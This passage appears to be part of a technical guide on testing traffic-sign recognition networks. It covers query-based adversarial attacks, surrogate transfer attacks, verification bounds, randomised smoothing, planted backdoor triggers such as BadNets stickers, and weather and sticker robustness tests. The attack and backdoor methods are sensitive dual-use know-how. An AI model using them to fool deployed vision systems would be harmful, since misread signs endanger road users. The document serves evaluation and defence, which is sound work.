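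HopSkipJump uses these flips to estimate a gradient. *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) describes it as needing significantly fewer queries than other black-box methods. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists several later ways to save queries, including one that estimates the gradient in a space with fewer dimensions than the image. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on finding a good direction towards a particular wrong class, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also aims to reduce queries. Neither is specific to traffic signs.

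Woitschek and Schneider (2023), who work for the car-parts supplier ZF, instead build a score from labels in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*. They add random noise to copies of an image and count how many copies the network still labels correctly. If the count drops from 46 out of 50 to 43 after a small change, the change has probably brought the image closer to an error. They can then estimate slopes with random patterns as before, but each score takes 50 queries. With 2,000 patterns, one gradient estimate takes 2 × 2,000 × 50 = 200,000 queries.

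### Training a surrogate

A tester can also train a surrogate, a network that imitates the target but can be inspected. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images made to mislead one network also mislead another trained for the same task. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used this property with only labels from the target.

1. The tester collects a small set of suitable images and queries the target for their labels.
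2. The tester trains the surrogate on these images and labels.
3. For each image, the program adds a copy, shifted in a direction in which the surrogate's output varies strongly. This doubles the set. The tester queries the target for the new labels, trains again, and repeats the step several times.
4. The tester runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting images to the target.

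For GTSRB, Papernot and colleagues started with 500 or 1,000 images and used six rounds, which by their formula takes 500 × 2⁶ = 32,000 or 1,000 × 2⁶ = 64,000 queries. They then used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value up or down by the same amount, ε. With ε at 0.3, the target misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered images, depending on the surrogate.

The surrogates classified signs poorly. Those trained from 1,000 starting images were 71.42% accurate, and the one trained from 500 was 60.12% accurate. Images made with the less accurate surrogate still transferred at least about as well, so a surrogate evidently does not need to copy the target network closely to be useful.

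The method uses its queries for training, and checking each altered image takes only one more. For a test set of 10,000 images, 64,000 queries come to fewer than seven per image. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) cut the total further by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds. With 800 queries, they made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered images, though neither classifier was a sign-recognition product.

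### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate images, changes them at random, rates them with a fitness function and carries the best into the next generation. The fitness function can use scores, labels or the behaviour of a whole vehicle. A population of 100 over 100 generations requires about 10,000 queries.

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, searched for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly. One part of the fitness function favours pairs that are close together and unlike the pairs already found, so the search covers many kinds of failure. For handwritten digits, they changed the curves that make up a digit instead of single pixels, so the result still looks like handwriting. A well-trained classifier failed mostly on digits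 that people also found hard to read, while a poorly trained one failed on clear digits. They also tested simulated lane keeping, but not traffic signs. The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists two related population-based searches for signs, one that places shadows on GTSRB signs and one that positions stickers to fool a sign detector.

A guided search may find more failures than an unguided one. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) ran a search with and without a map of influential image regions. SIFT lacks this kind of direct comparison. The map raised the median success rate from 57.5% to 70.0%, but their network steers a small robot, so the figures do not apply to sign classifiers. They also calculated the map from the network's gradients. A black-box tester doesn't have these,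 but might take the map from a surrogate model instead.

### One network under several searches

Most published success rates were measured on different networks, so they can't show which search is better. Woitschek and Schneider compared white-box and black-box searches on one public network, which is more than 99.9% accurate on GTSRB. Each search started from a clean picture of a stop sign and had to find a perturbation that made the network output "60 km/h". They then tested the altered sign in 1,000 simulated views with different angles, sizes, colours and backgrounds. The query counts in the table are calculated from their settings.

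| Access and method | Still read as "stop" | Read as "60" | Queries per gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.4% | 98.2% | None |
| Scores, 100 patterns | 50.7% | 46.8% | 200 |
| Scores, 500 patterns | 14.1% | 81.1% | 1,000 |
| Scores, 2,000 patterns | 5.0% | 92.7% | 4,000 |
| Labels, 2,000 patterns, 5 noisy copies | 12.1% | 84.3% | 20,000 |
| Labels, 2,000 patterns, 50 noisy copies | 7.5% | 90.6% | 200,000 |
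| Surrogate with the target's design | 3.8% | 95.8% | None after training |
| Surrogate with another design, trained without sign images | 4.2% | 94.8% | None after training |

A tester who used 100 patterns would report that the network still recognises the stop sign in half of the views. With 2,000 patterns the figure is 5%, and with white-box access it is close to zero. With access only to labels, the search gave a slightly worse result and needed 50 times as many queries.

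The surrogates did about as well as the best score-based search. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, states that estimating gradients from scores succeeds more often than using a surrogate, because scores contain more information than labels. That ranking evidently doesn't hold for every network and budget.

The perturbations in the table were strong and obvious to a person. When Woitschek and Schneider made the search favour less visible changes, the network still classified 18.1% of views as "stop" under the white-box perturbation and between 26.1% and 38.9% under the black-box ones. The gap between the white-box and black-box methods grew from 3 to 7 percentage points with strong perturbations to 8 to 21 points with less visible ones. The black-box results are for a single sign, although Woitschek and Schneider state that other pairs of signs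 behaved similarly.

### Why a weak search makes a network look robust

The simplest reason a search misses failures is that its budget is too small. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Delft University of Technology), Gao estimated gradients from the scores of a traffic-sign detector. After one step, 27.33% of the detections were wrong, compared with 60.56% after ten, so stopping after one step would have missed more than half of these failures.

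More queries may not help if the network's outputs hide the gradient. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes a defence that deliberately hides it by making the outputs partly random. In the example of the red value, the two scores differed by only 0.004. Random noise of about 0.01 in each score would swamp that difference and make the estimated slope nearly worthless, even though the image would be just as close to an error as before.

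Rounding can also make gradients disappear when a network converts its raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. In a two-class network, if the correct class leads by 20 in raw score, its converted score is about 0.999999998. If a change cuts the lead to 15, the converted score is still about 0.9999997. To six decimals both are 1.000000, so the measured slope is zero even though the lead fell by a quarter. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, reports on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method intended to make them robust. Attacks on these networks tended to succeed significantly more often when the attacks used raw scores.

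Earlier studies had found that certain defences made adversarial examples harder to construct. Papernot, Jha and colleagues got past these defences by using their surrogate, which has its own gradients and is unaffected by a defence built into the target. The target still misclassified the resulting images. It had looked robust in the earlier studies because their searches had failed to find such images.

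A badly chosen limit on the perturbation can have the same effect. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) tested the network design that Woitschek and Schneider had used, retrained on GTSRB. They altered one stop sign using a white-box search that favoured small grey marks resembling dirt, and another using a search that allowed strong colours. They then printed both signs and filmed them with a moving camera. The network gave the intended wrong answer in 0% of frames showing the grey marks and 100% of frames showing the strong colours. Each figure measures the network's robustness to only one kind of change.

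### What a fair report states

A success rate means little unless the report also states the tester's access, the query budget, the distance limit and the success criterion. Access includes the tester's data as well as whether the tester sees scores or only labels. A tester who trains a surrogate on GTSRB photographs, for example, has data similar to the target's training data.

The budget should include all queries, even those used to train a surrogate or made on images where the search failed. Woitschek and Schneider give the number of patterns per estimate, but a reader would also need the number of steps to calculate the total. A curve of success against queries is better than a single figure because it shows whether the search was still finding new errors when it stopped.

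The report must give the scale of the pixel values along with the distance measure and limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 in every value would be easy to see. Papernot, Jha and colleagues first divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, so their ε of 0.3 probably means 0.3 standard deviations. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the change would be at most 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale.

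The success criterion can alter the result even more. Across Gao's ten steps, 40.1% of 2,626 detections were failures, but nearly all of these were signs that the detector missed, and only 39 (1.5% of all detections) were signs given the wrong class. Woitschek and Schneider also placed black rectangles on a stop sign by hand, guided by the regions that their searches had changed most. If any error counts as a success, the rectangles worked about as well as the less visible white-box perturbation, since the network still classified the sign as "stop" in 18.9% of views, compared with 18.1%. If only a reading of "60" counts, they worked far less well, succeeding in 46.9% of views compared with 76.4%.

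A report should also leave out images that the network misclassified before any change, as Wu and colleagues did, or count them separately.

The choice of network affects how strong a search appears. Pavlitska and colleagues found that two networks used in many sign studies, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, are significantly easier to mislead than general-purpose designs, so a search tested only on these two may fail on other networks. If a developer can also run a white-box search on the same network under the same limits, the gap between the two results is the minimum that the black-box search missed.

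## If a search finds no failure, is the network safe?

No, a search that finds no failure shows only that the network read the tested images correctly. To rule out failures on untested images, a tester needs something besides queries, such as the network's weights or a limit on how fast its scores can change as the image changes. A single misread image is enough to prove that the network can fail, and anyone can confirm it with one query.

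### The maximum safe radius

The maximum safe radius of an image is its distance from the nearest adversarial example. Wu and colleagues define it as

MSR(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ among all images x′ within distance d of x that the network labels differently,

where d is the largest change that the tester wants to consider. If no such image exists, they set the radius to a value just above d. They also define a version for one particular wrong label, which can be larger but never smaller.

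The radius is easy to calculate for the toy classifier from the first section, which outputs "80" when its three grey pixels add up to more than 1.5. They add up to 1.6, so the label changes once they lose 0.1 in total. The smallest such change, measured by L2 or L∞, takes about 0.033 from each pixel.

| Distance measure | Nearest example in the first section | Maximum safe radius |
|---|---|---|
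| L0 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.17 | 0.058 |
| L∞ | 0.10 | 0.033 |

Every adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius. A longer search can lower that bound, as the tree search does when it finds a closer example. A failed search gives no lower bound. Suppose a tester darkens one pixel of the toy image at a time, by up to 0.09. The search finds nothing because the sum stays above 1.5, but the true L∞ radius is about a third of 0.09, so the tester would be wrong to conclude that changes of up to 0.09 are harmless.

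Even a good white-box search can miss a failure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a set of tests called SoundnessBench, whose designers gave some networks counterexamples that are hard to find by following the gradient. They wanted to catch programs that wrongly declare such networks safe.

### Covering the gaps between tested images

Wicker et al. and Wu et al. both try to turn a search into a proof by bounding how much the network's scores can change between tested images. They assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a fixed number ħ such that no score differs by more than ħ × r between two images a distance r apart. Both groups note that the standard types of network layer have this property.

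With a known ħ, a single query already proves something. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin g. In the worst case, its own score falls at the maximum rate while the other rises at the maximum rate, so the label cannot change within a distance of

g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂),

where ħ₁ and ħ₂ are the constants for the two classes. With more than two classes, the tester uses the largest sum.

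A one-dimensional example shows how several queries combine. A tester darkens a photograph of an 80 km/h sign evenly by an amount between 0 and 0.2. The network has only two classes, "80" and "30", whose scores add up to 1, and ħ is 5 for both. The tester queries the network at three points, separated by a step of τ = 0.1.

| Darkening | Score for "80" | Score for "30" | Margin | Distance covered on each side |
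|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.052 |

Every amount of darkening from 0 to 0.2 is within 0.05 of a tested point, and each tested point covers more than 0.05 on either side. Three queries are therefore enough to prove that the label stays the same throughout this range.

If the last score had been 0.68 instead of 0.76, the proof would have failed. The last point would cover the range only down to 0.164, and the middle point covers only up to 0.160. At 0.162, in the gap between them, the score for "80" could be as low as 0.49. The tester would have to query another point there or use a smaller step.

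An image with many values works the same way, except that the tested points form a grid. The grid contains every image whose values each differ from the original by a whole number of steps τ. If the game between the two players explores all of these images, it finds the closest adversarial example on the grid. The Lipschitz constant then has to cover the images between grid points. Wicker and colleagues give the condition as

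τ ≤ 2ℓ / ħ,

where ℓ is the smallest change in the original class's score that can accompany a change of label. With ħ = 5 and ℓ = 0.25, the step could be 0.1, as in the example.

### Problems with the guarantee

Wicker and colleagues define ℓ as a minimum over all pairs of images with different labels, which makes the condition impossible to meet. Suppose the network in the example switches from "80" to "30" at some greater amount of darkening, and the score for "80" is 0.501 just before the switch and 0.499 just after. This pair limits ℓ to at most 0.002 and the step to at most 0.0008. Pairs closer to the switch give smaller limits, and because the scores change continuously, the limit shrinks to zero.

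They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images. Few photographs lie very close to a boundary between classes, so this estimate will usually be too high, and a step calculated from it may leave gaps.

A second flaw in the condition is that it measures distance by L1, the sum of all the differences, but assumes that every image is within τ/2 of the grid. That is true only in one dimension. In an image with two values, the centre of a grid cell is τ/2 from the nearest corner in each direction, so the L1 distance is τ. In an image with 3,072 values, it is 1,536τ. The condition works as written only if the tester measures ħ by L∞ distance.

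Wu and colleagues fix both problems. They calculate a separate margin at each grid image, as in the table above, so images elsewhere cannot reduce it to zero. They also replace τ with the diagonal of a grid cell. For n values, the diagonal is nτ under L1, √n × τ under L2 and τ under L∞. This diagonal must not exceed 2g / (ħ₁ + ħ₂) at any grid image.

This version can prove that a range of changes is safe, but it can't locate the boundary of an unsafe range. Suppose the label switches at a darkening of 0.3. Some grid point lies within τ/2 of the switch, and the slope limits how large its margin can be over that distance. The point therefore covers at most the distance to the switch, so the condition fails unless the point covers exactly τ/2. To prove a lower bound on the radius, a tester has to choose a range that stops short of the nearest adversarial example.

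A bigger obstacle is that a black-box tester cannot observe ħ. The tester can measure slopes between queried images, but these give only a lower bound on ħ, and the proof needs an upper bound. In the table, the steepest slope between neighbouring points is 1. If the true ħ were 50, the score for "80" could fall from 0.85 to 0.40 and recover, all between 0.041 and 0.059, and the three queries would still return the same scores. A tester who receives only labels cannot calculate the margins either.

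Wu and colleagues describe their method as mainly black-box because it needs only the constant ħ. However, the tools they recommend for estimating ħ, such as CROWN, need the network's structure and weights. A supplier could calculate ħ and disclose only that number, but the tester would have to trust the supplier's calculation.

A loose constant is easy to calculate from the weights but often useless. One way to calculate it is to multiply together the most that each layer can magnify a change. If four layers can each magnify a change tenfold, ħ is at most 10,000. Even a perfect margin of 1 then covers a distance of only 1/20,000, which is far less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph, 1/255.

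The last problem is the size of the grid. Wu and colleagues prove that the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of values in the image. Even if each of the 3,072 values can only stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, the grid has 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images. Ordinary digital photographs lie on a grid with a step of 1/255. A complete search of that grid would need no Lipschitz constant, but no computer could finish it. For black-box testing, the method is practical only for changes with one or two parameters, such as even darkening. Checking a thousand steps of darkening takes 40 seconds at 25 queries a second, although the tester would still need a trustworthy ħ.

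### The bounds that DeepGame found

DeepGame, the tool by Wu and colleagues, computes upper and lower bounds on the radius. Tree search lowers the upper bound, while A* explores the grid outwards from the original image and raises the lower bound as it finishes each level. If both searches could run for long enough, the bounds would meet at the distance of the closest adversarial example on the grid.

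The method was demonstrated on one MNIST image, a handwritten 4. After a few rounds, the upper bound was an L2 distance of 2.84, equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound was 0.012, equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three of its 255 brightness steps. The true radius could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

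Wu and colleagues describe the area within the lower bound as absolutely safe. But by their theorem, the nearest adversarial example may be up to half a cell diagonal closer than the nearest one on the grid. For an image of 784 pixels, that distance is 14τ. A lower bound for grid images therefore holds for all images only after the tester subtracts this distance.

For traffic signs, they plot both bounds for a GTSRB photograph of a "keep right" sign but don't state the values. In another GTSRB image, the network classified a "go right or straight" sign as "go left or straight" after a change of 0.88 in L2 distance. The radius of this second image is therefore at most 0.88, about half the distance produced by turning one black pixel white in a colour image. The example alone gives no lower bound.

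They divided a photograph of a 70 km/h sign into ten groups of pixels and reported that at least one group is robust, because tree search found no adversarial example within it. The failed search does not prove that none exists.

More computing time narrows the gap between the bounds only slowly. A round of tree search typically took minutes, and a round of A* took minutes to hours as its tree grew. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes in more groups of pixels on the MNIST image without adding rounds, the gap widened.

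### Proofs that use the weights

A developer with the weights can prove robustness without testing images one by one. For example, if each pixel in the toy classifier's input can change by at most 0.03, the lowest possible sum is 1.6 − 3 × 0.03 = 1.51, so the label stays "80".

Formal verification programs do something similar for every layer of a network. They start with the permitted range of each input value and calculate limits on what each neuron can output. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, the property holds. Often the limits are too loose to decide. The programs then split the problem into cases, for example according to whether a certain neuron is active, and calculate tighter limits for each case. They continue until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

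*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes three traffic-sign networks with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. All are binarised, meaning they store most weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. On GTSRB, the two partly binarised networks are 96.45% and 95.28% accurate, and the fully binarised one is 81.54% accurate. If such a network also rounds its intermediate values to +1 or −1, its scores can jump, so it has no Lipschitz constant and the grid argument doesn't apply.

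The designers chose three random GTSRB test images for each network and five limits on how much each pixel value can change (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently out of 255). With three networks, this makes 45 problems. Each has a time limit of 480 seconds, so the whole set fits into six hours.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists counterexamples for at least 14 of these 45 problems. The program α,β-CROWN found each of them in about 8.5 seconds, while three other programs gave no answer. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) had reported that some problems with the same numbers had no counterexample. The images may have changed between the two years, or some of the verdicts may be wrong.

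The 2026 competition gives a clearer breakdown for CIFAR10. The networks were specially trained to make proofs easier, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The table's shares of misread images and counterexamples are calculated from the published accuracies and timeouts.

| Network and largest change per value | Misread before any change | Proven robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
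|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 16.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 14.6% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 42.8% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |

The wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one at the same limit, but the program could prove less about it. Verification separates the proven images from the undecided ones, whereas a black-box search would group both under "no failure found".

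Whether a program can settle a problem depends a lot on the network's number of inputs. In the same competition, three programs settled all 186 problems for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each of these networks has five inputs, compared with thousands for a photograph.

A proof also covers only the changes it allows. In one set of problems in the competition, a camera moves while viewing an object, but by as little as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a car's windscreen vibrates. For another set, which tests an object detector, the designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

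The programs can be wrong. The 2026 results list 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, an early prototype, 94 for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once. Claimed proofs are harder to check, so the organisers usually detect a false one only when another program finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

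Rounding is another source of doubt, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic but a chip rounds every result. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted change, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow this. But the label of an image very close to a class boundary can still depend on the software or chip, so a proof about the developer's network may not hold exactly for the version in a car.

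### A certificate from added noise

Randomised smoothing can give a certificate from queries alone, even if the network returns only labels. It does this by replacing the original classifier with one that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label.

Adding noise limits how quickly the vote can change, however steep or irregular the network is, because the clouds of noisy copies before and after a small change to the original image largely overlap. The tester chooses the noise and so knows this limit, which replaces the unknown ħ.

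For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the label of the new classifier cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts this share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 97.7% gives about 2.

The tester has to estimate the share from a sample. Suppose the tester first uses a small batch to choose the label "80", then makes 1,000 new copies of the photograph with σ = 0.25, and the network labels 950 of them "80". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 92.5%, which gives R = 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36. The remaining 0.1% is the probability that an unlucky sample makes R too large. This risk applies to each image separately, so a claim about many images needs further statistics.

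More queries can increase the certified radius, but only up to a point. If all 1,000 copies receive the label "80", R is about 0.62. If all 100,000 copies in a larger test receive that label, R is about 0.95, but the test takes over an hour at 25 queries a second.

A radius of 0.36 is small for a photograph with 3,072 values. It covers a change of 0.0065 in every value, which is less than two brightness steps out of 255. Turning one black pixel white moves the image a distance of 1.7, and darkening every value by 0.1 moves it about 5.5, so both changes fall outside the radius. Most stickers and rotations also fall far outside it.

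The certificate applies only to the classifier that takes the vote. If a supplier's unit classifies each image once, a vote in the laboratory proves nothing about that unit. To use the certificate on the road, the car would have to take a similar vote on every frame. With 1,000 noisy copies of each frame and 25 frames a second, that would mean 25,000 classifications a second. Heavy noise can also make an ordinary network misread signs. A developer can reduce this problem by training the network on noisy images, but a black-box tester can't retrain it.

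Some traffic-sign systems already take a vote over successive frames, but this vote gives no such certificate. The differences between frames come from the road, the light and the car's movement, and they don't follow a known noise distribution.

### Failures that someone has hidden

The failures described so far in this section were accidental, but someone who trains or supplies a network can also plant one on purpose. A planted trigger is a pattern that makes the network output a label the attacker chose. The network still classifies images without the trigger normally.

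The BadNets experiment, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017, demonstrated this with American traffic signs. Their network did about as well on ordinary test images as an honestly trained one, but it usually read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a small sticker of a kind they had chosen. A tester with thousands of ordinary sign photographs would have had no reason to suspect the network.

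Random changes would be unlikely to reveal such a trigger if it required an exact pattern. A patch of four by four colour pixels has 48 values. Even if each value could only be fully on or off, there would be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible patches. Trying them all at one position would take more than 350,000 years at 25 queries a second. But real triggers may still work when the pattern is slightly different, which makes them easier to find. Part of a pattern may also affect the scores, which would help a guided search find the rest.

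In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a trigger to any classifier so that no efficient query-only test can distinguish the altered classifier from the original. The attacker can then change the label of any input with a slight perturbation. The maximum safe radius could therefore be tiny around every image, and no practical amount of black-box testing would reveal it.

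The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A computer can calculate a one-way function easily but cannot feasibly reverse it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but digital signatures depend on them, and few cryptographers doubt their existence. The word "efficient" excludes a tester with unlimited computing time, who could in principle try every input.

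The result doesn't contradict randomised smoothing, because a smoothing certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of an image, and noise would almost always destroy a trigger that requires exact pixel values. The result also doesn't show how often attackers plant triggers, or whether such a trigger would still work after being printed on a sign and photographed from a moving car.

Access to the weights may help, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim that this trigger would escape a white-box inspection. A formal proof that no permitted change to a photograph alters the network's answer also rules out every trigger within that limit, planted or accidental. But the traffic-sign problems allow each pixel to change by at most 15 brightness steps, and a sticker usually changes some pixels by more. A buyer with only black-box access has to look for evidence outside the test results, such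 as records of who trained the network and on which images.

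## How are weather, dirt and stickers turned into tests?

A proof about small pixel changes usually doesn't cover a sticker or a rainy evening, which change an image far more. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says a reliable system has to handle conditions such as varying light, reflections, partly hidden signs, and dirt or damage on signs and sensors. A tester writes a program that imitates each condition, applies it to ordinary photographs and submits the altered photographs to the network.

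### Why pixel distances describe road conditions poorly

Suppose a digit has a black vertical stroke eight pixels tall on a white background, and the sign appears one pixel further to the right in the next frame, a shift a driver would not notice. Eight pixels along the left edge of the stroke turn white and eight along its right edge turn black. That changes 48 colour values, three per pixel, from one extreme to the other, so the L2 distance for this stroke alone is √48, or about 6.9, and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

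A limit of 0.1 on the L∞ distance excludes this harmless shift. It still permits at least 2³⁰⁷² patterns that slightly raise or lower each colour value in a 32 by 32 photograph, and a camera would almost never record any of them. Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024), in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, give this as their reason for testing with blur, fog, snow and rain. They consider such natural changes a more practical concern than adversarial inputs, which seldom occur by chance.

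A robustness property describes a condition directly. It consists of a transformation, a range for its strength, and a test oracle that gives the correct output. One such property is that the label must stay the same when the tester rotates the photograph by any angle from −15 to +15 degrees. In symbols, the network N satisfies the property for an image x with correct label y if

N(T(x, θ)) = y for every θ in the range,

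where T is the transformation and θ its strength, in this case the angle.

The property has one adjustable number, the angle, instead of 3,072, so a tester can cover the range fairly densely. Trying every half degree takes 61 queries per photograph. A network with 99.0% accuracy reads about 12,504 of the GTSRB test images correctly, and testing all of those takes about 763,000 queries, or 8.5 hours at 25 queries a second. The network could still fail at an angle between two tested ones.

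### Deciding what the correct answer is

The rotation test is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs follow a known rule. Software engineers use it when they can't independently determine the correct output. For example, a tester can't easily check a calculated sine by hand, but can check that the program gives the same result for 20 and 160 degrees. For a sign classifier, the rule may be that a photograph and a darkened copy get the same label. The tester could then use hours of unlabelled dashcam video. However, a network that reads an 80 km/h sign as 30 in both versions passes this test, so the tester needs labelled photographs to catch the error.

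The rule for the correct output has to match the transformation. A mirrored "keep right" sign is a "keep left" sign, so a network that still outputs "keep right" is wrong. A mirrored priority sign looks the same, while a mirrored 80 is not a valid sign. In *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues mirrored only images of signs whose class stays the same. A tester could also mirror arrow signs and change the expected label to match, for example from "keep right" to "keep left".

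Heavy blur may erase the digits from the photograph, although the physical sign is still an 80. The best output would then be "unreadable", which a classifier with 43 sign classes can't give. Berghoff and colleagues suggest letting the classifier reject some inputs.

One way to set the range is to measure how well people read the same altered images. The table shows an invented experiment with blurred speed limit signs.

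| Blur width in pixels | People correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% |
| 3 | 60% | 45% |

If the tester decides beforehand that people must read at least 95% of the images correctly, the test range ends at a blur width of 2. The network's 82% accuracy at that width is a clear weakness, because the images still contain enough information to read the sign. Its 45% at a width of 3 is harder to interpret. The tester should still record those outputs, since a car has to behave safely even in such blur, and a network that confidently classified an unreadable 30 sign as an 80 would be dangerous.

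Otte and colleagues set their ranges without people. They strengthened each change separately until the network's average performance fell by about 1%, and used that strength as the limit. This is easy to automate, but a fragile network reaches the 1% drop sooner and therefore gets milder tests. Comparing two networks requires using the same ranges for both.

### The BSI case study

Berghoff and colleagues tested two networks that they had trained on GTSRB. The larger one, which they call pre-trained, is based on the standard Inception-v3 design and had first been trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. It takes 299 by 299 pixel images and is 99.0% accurate. The self-trained network is a smaller version without this earlier training. It takes 32 by 32 pixel images and is 97.4% accurate.

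Their properties cover the following changes.

| Kind of change | Properties |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise |
| Separate pixels | A few pixels changed by any amount (L0), or all pixels changed slightly (L∞) |
| Geometry and sharpness | Rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, blurring, sharpening, mirroring |
| Colour | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, greyscale, colour depth |
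| Specific to the task | Uneven brightness, and a sticker of varying position, size and angle |

The robustness score for each property is

images read correctly under every tested change / images read correctly before any change.

A photograph counts as a failure if the network misreads it at even one of 61 angles. A score of 90% for rotation therefore means that the network misread 10% of the photographs at one or more angles, not that it misreads 10% of rotated signs. To estimate the share of rotated signs it misreads, the tester would also have to know how often each angle occurs on the road.

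Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, and basic colour changes such as brightness and hue. The self-trained network was less robust to scaling. A search that could change a limited number of pixels by any amount found failures for more than a third of that network's images.

The lowest scores among these general tests were for small changes to all pixels. The self-trained network was robust on about half of the images and the pre-trained network on almost none, although the pre-trained network is more accurate. The pre-trained network has 268,203 input values and the self-trained one has 3,072, so a search has far more values to alter in the pre-trained network. This may not explain the gap, because Berghoff and colleagues state that they allowed for the difference in resolution.

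The tests designed for traffic signs were also hard for the networks. The basic brightness test makes the whole image lighter or darker by the same amount. The uneven version makes some parts lighter and others darker, as happens when sunlight falls on part of a sign. Both networks were much less robust to uneven brightness than to the basic version, and their robustness to a single sticker was very low. A tester who ran only the basic brightness test would have concluded that the networks handled changes in light well.

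The training may partly explain the good scores. Berghoff and colleagues trained both networks on copies of the photographs that they had randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and slightly altered in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They found that robustness to a change at least partly matched how well the training had covered it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the listed training changes don't include noise, yet both networks handled Gaussian noise well.

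### What a black-box tester could repeat

Nearly all of these tests need only queries. The tester's program rotates the photograph or adds the sticker, and the network only has to return a label. The L∞ test may be an exception, because the article does not name its search method. If the search used gradients, a tester with only black-box access would probably find fewer failures and report a higher score.

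The number of queries needed is a greater obstacle. A sticker has a horizontal and a vertical position, a size and an angle. Ten values for each make 10,000 combinations, which take under seven minutes per photograph at 25 queries a second but 58 days for all 12,504 photographs. For uneven brightness, a tester who divides the image into 16 squares and tries five brightness levels in each has 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, versions of one photograph to test. The tester therefore has to sample the versions or use one of the guided searches described earlier, and either can miss failures.

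Berghoff and colleagues expect networks in production cars to be more robust on average, because car makers can train them with far greater resources. This is plausible, but they tested no production networks. They wrote that using models this brittle in safety-relevant applications "seems audacious". Networks have since reached 99.9% accuracy on GTSRB, but high accuracy on clean photographs is weak evidence that a network can handle stickers, as the network with 99.0% accuracy shows.

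### Fixed sets of graded conditions

The tester can also use a ready-made collection of altered images. CURE-TSR, which Temel and colleagues published in 2017, contains real and computer-generated signs under conditions such as rain, snow, haze, darkness and a dirty lens. Each condition has five levels of severity, so a tester can see at which level a network starts to fail. Because everyone tests with the same images, two groups can also compare their networks directly.

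Accuracy at each level can be higher than the robustness score for the whole range, because the network may misread different images at different levels. Suppose it misreads ten out of 100 images at level 2 only, and ten others at level 3 only. Its accuracy is 90% at both levels, but its robustness score for the whole range is 80%.

Berghoff and colleagues note that the networks in the earlier CURE-TSR study were at most 90% accurate, so their own results apply to considerably better classifiers. They also intended testers to repeat the method, adding new properties as they learn how a network fails. A fixed collection of images can't adapt in this way, and developers can eventually tune a network to it.

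### When conditions occur together

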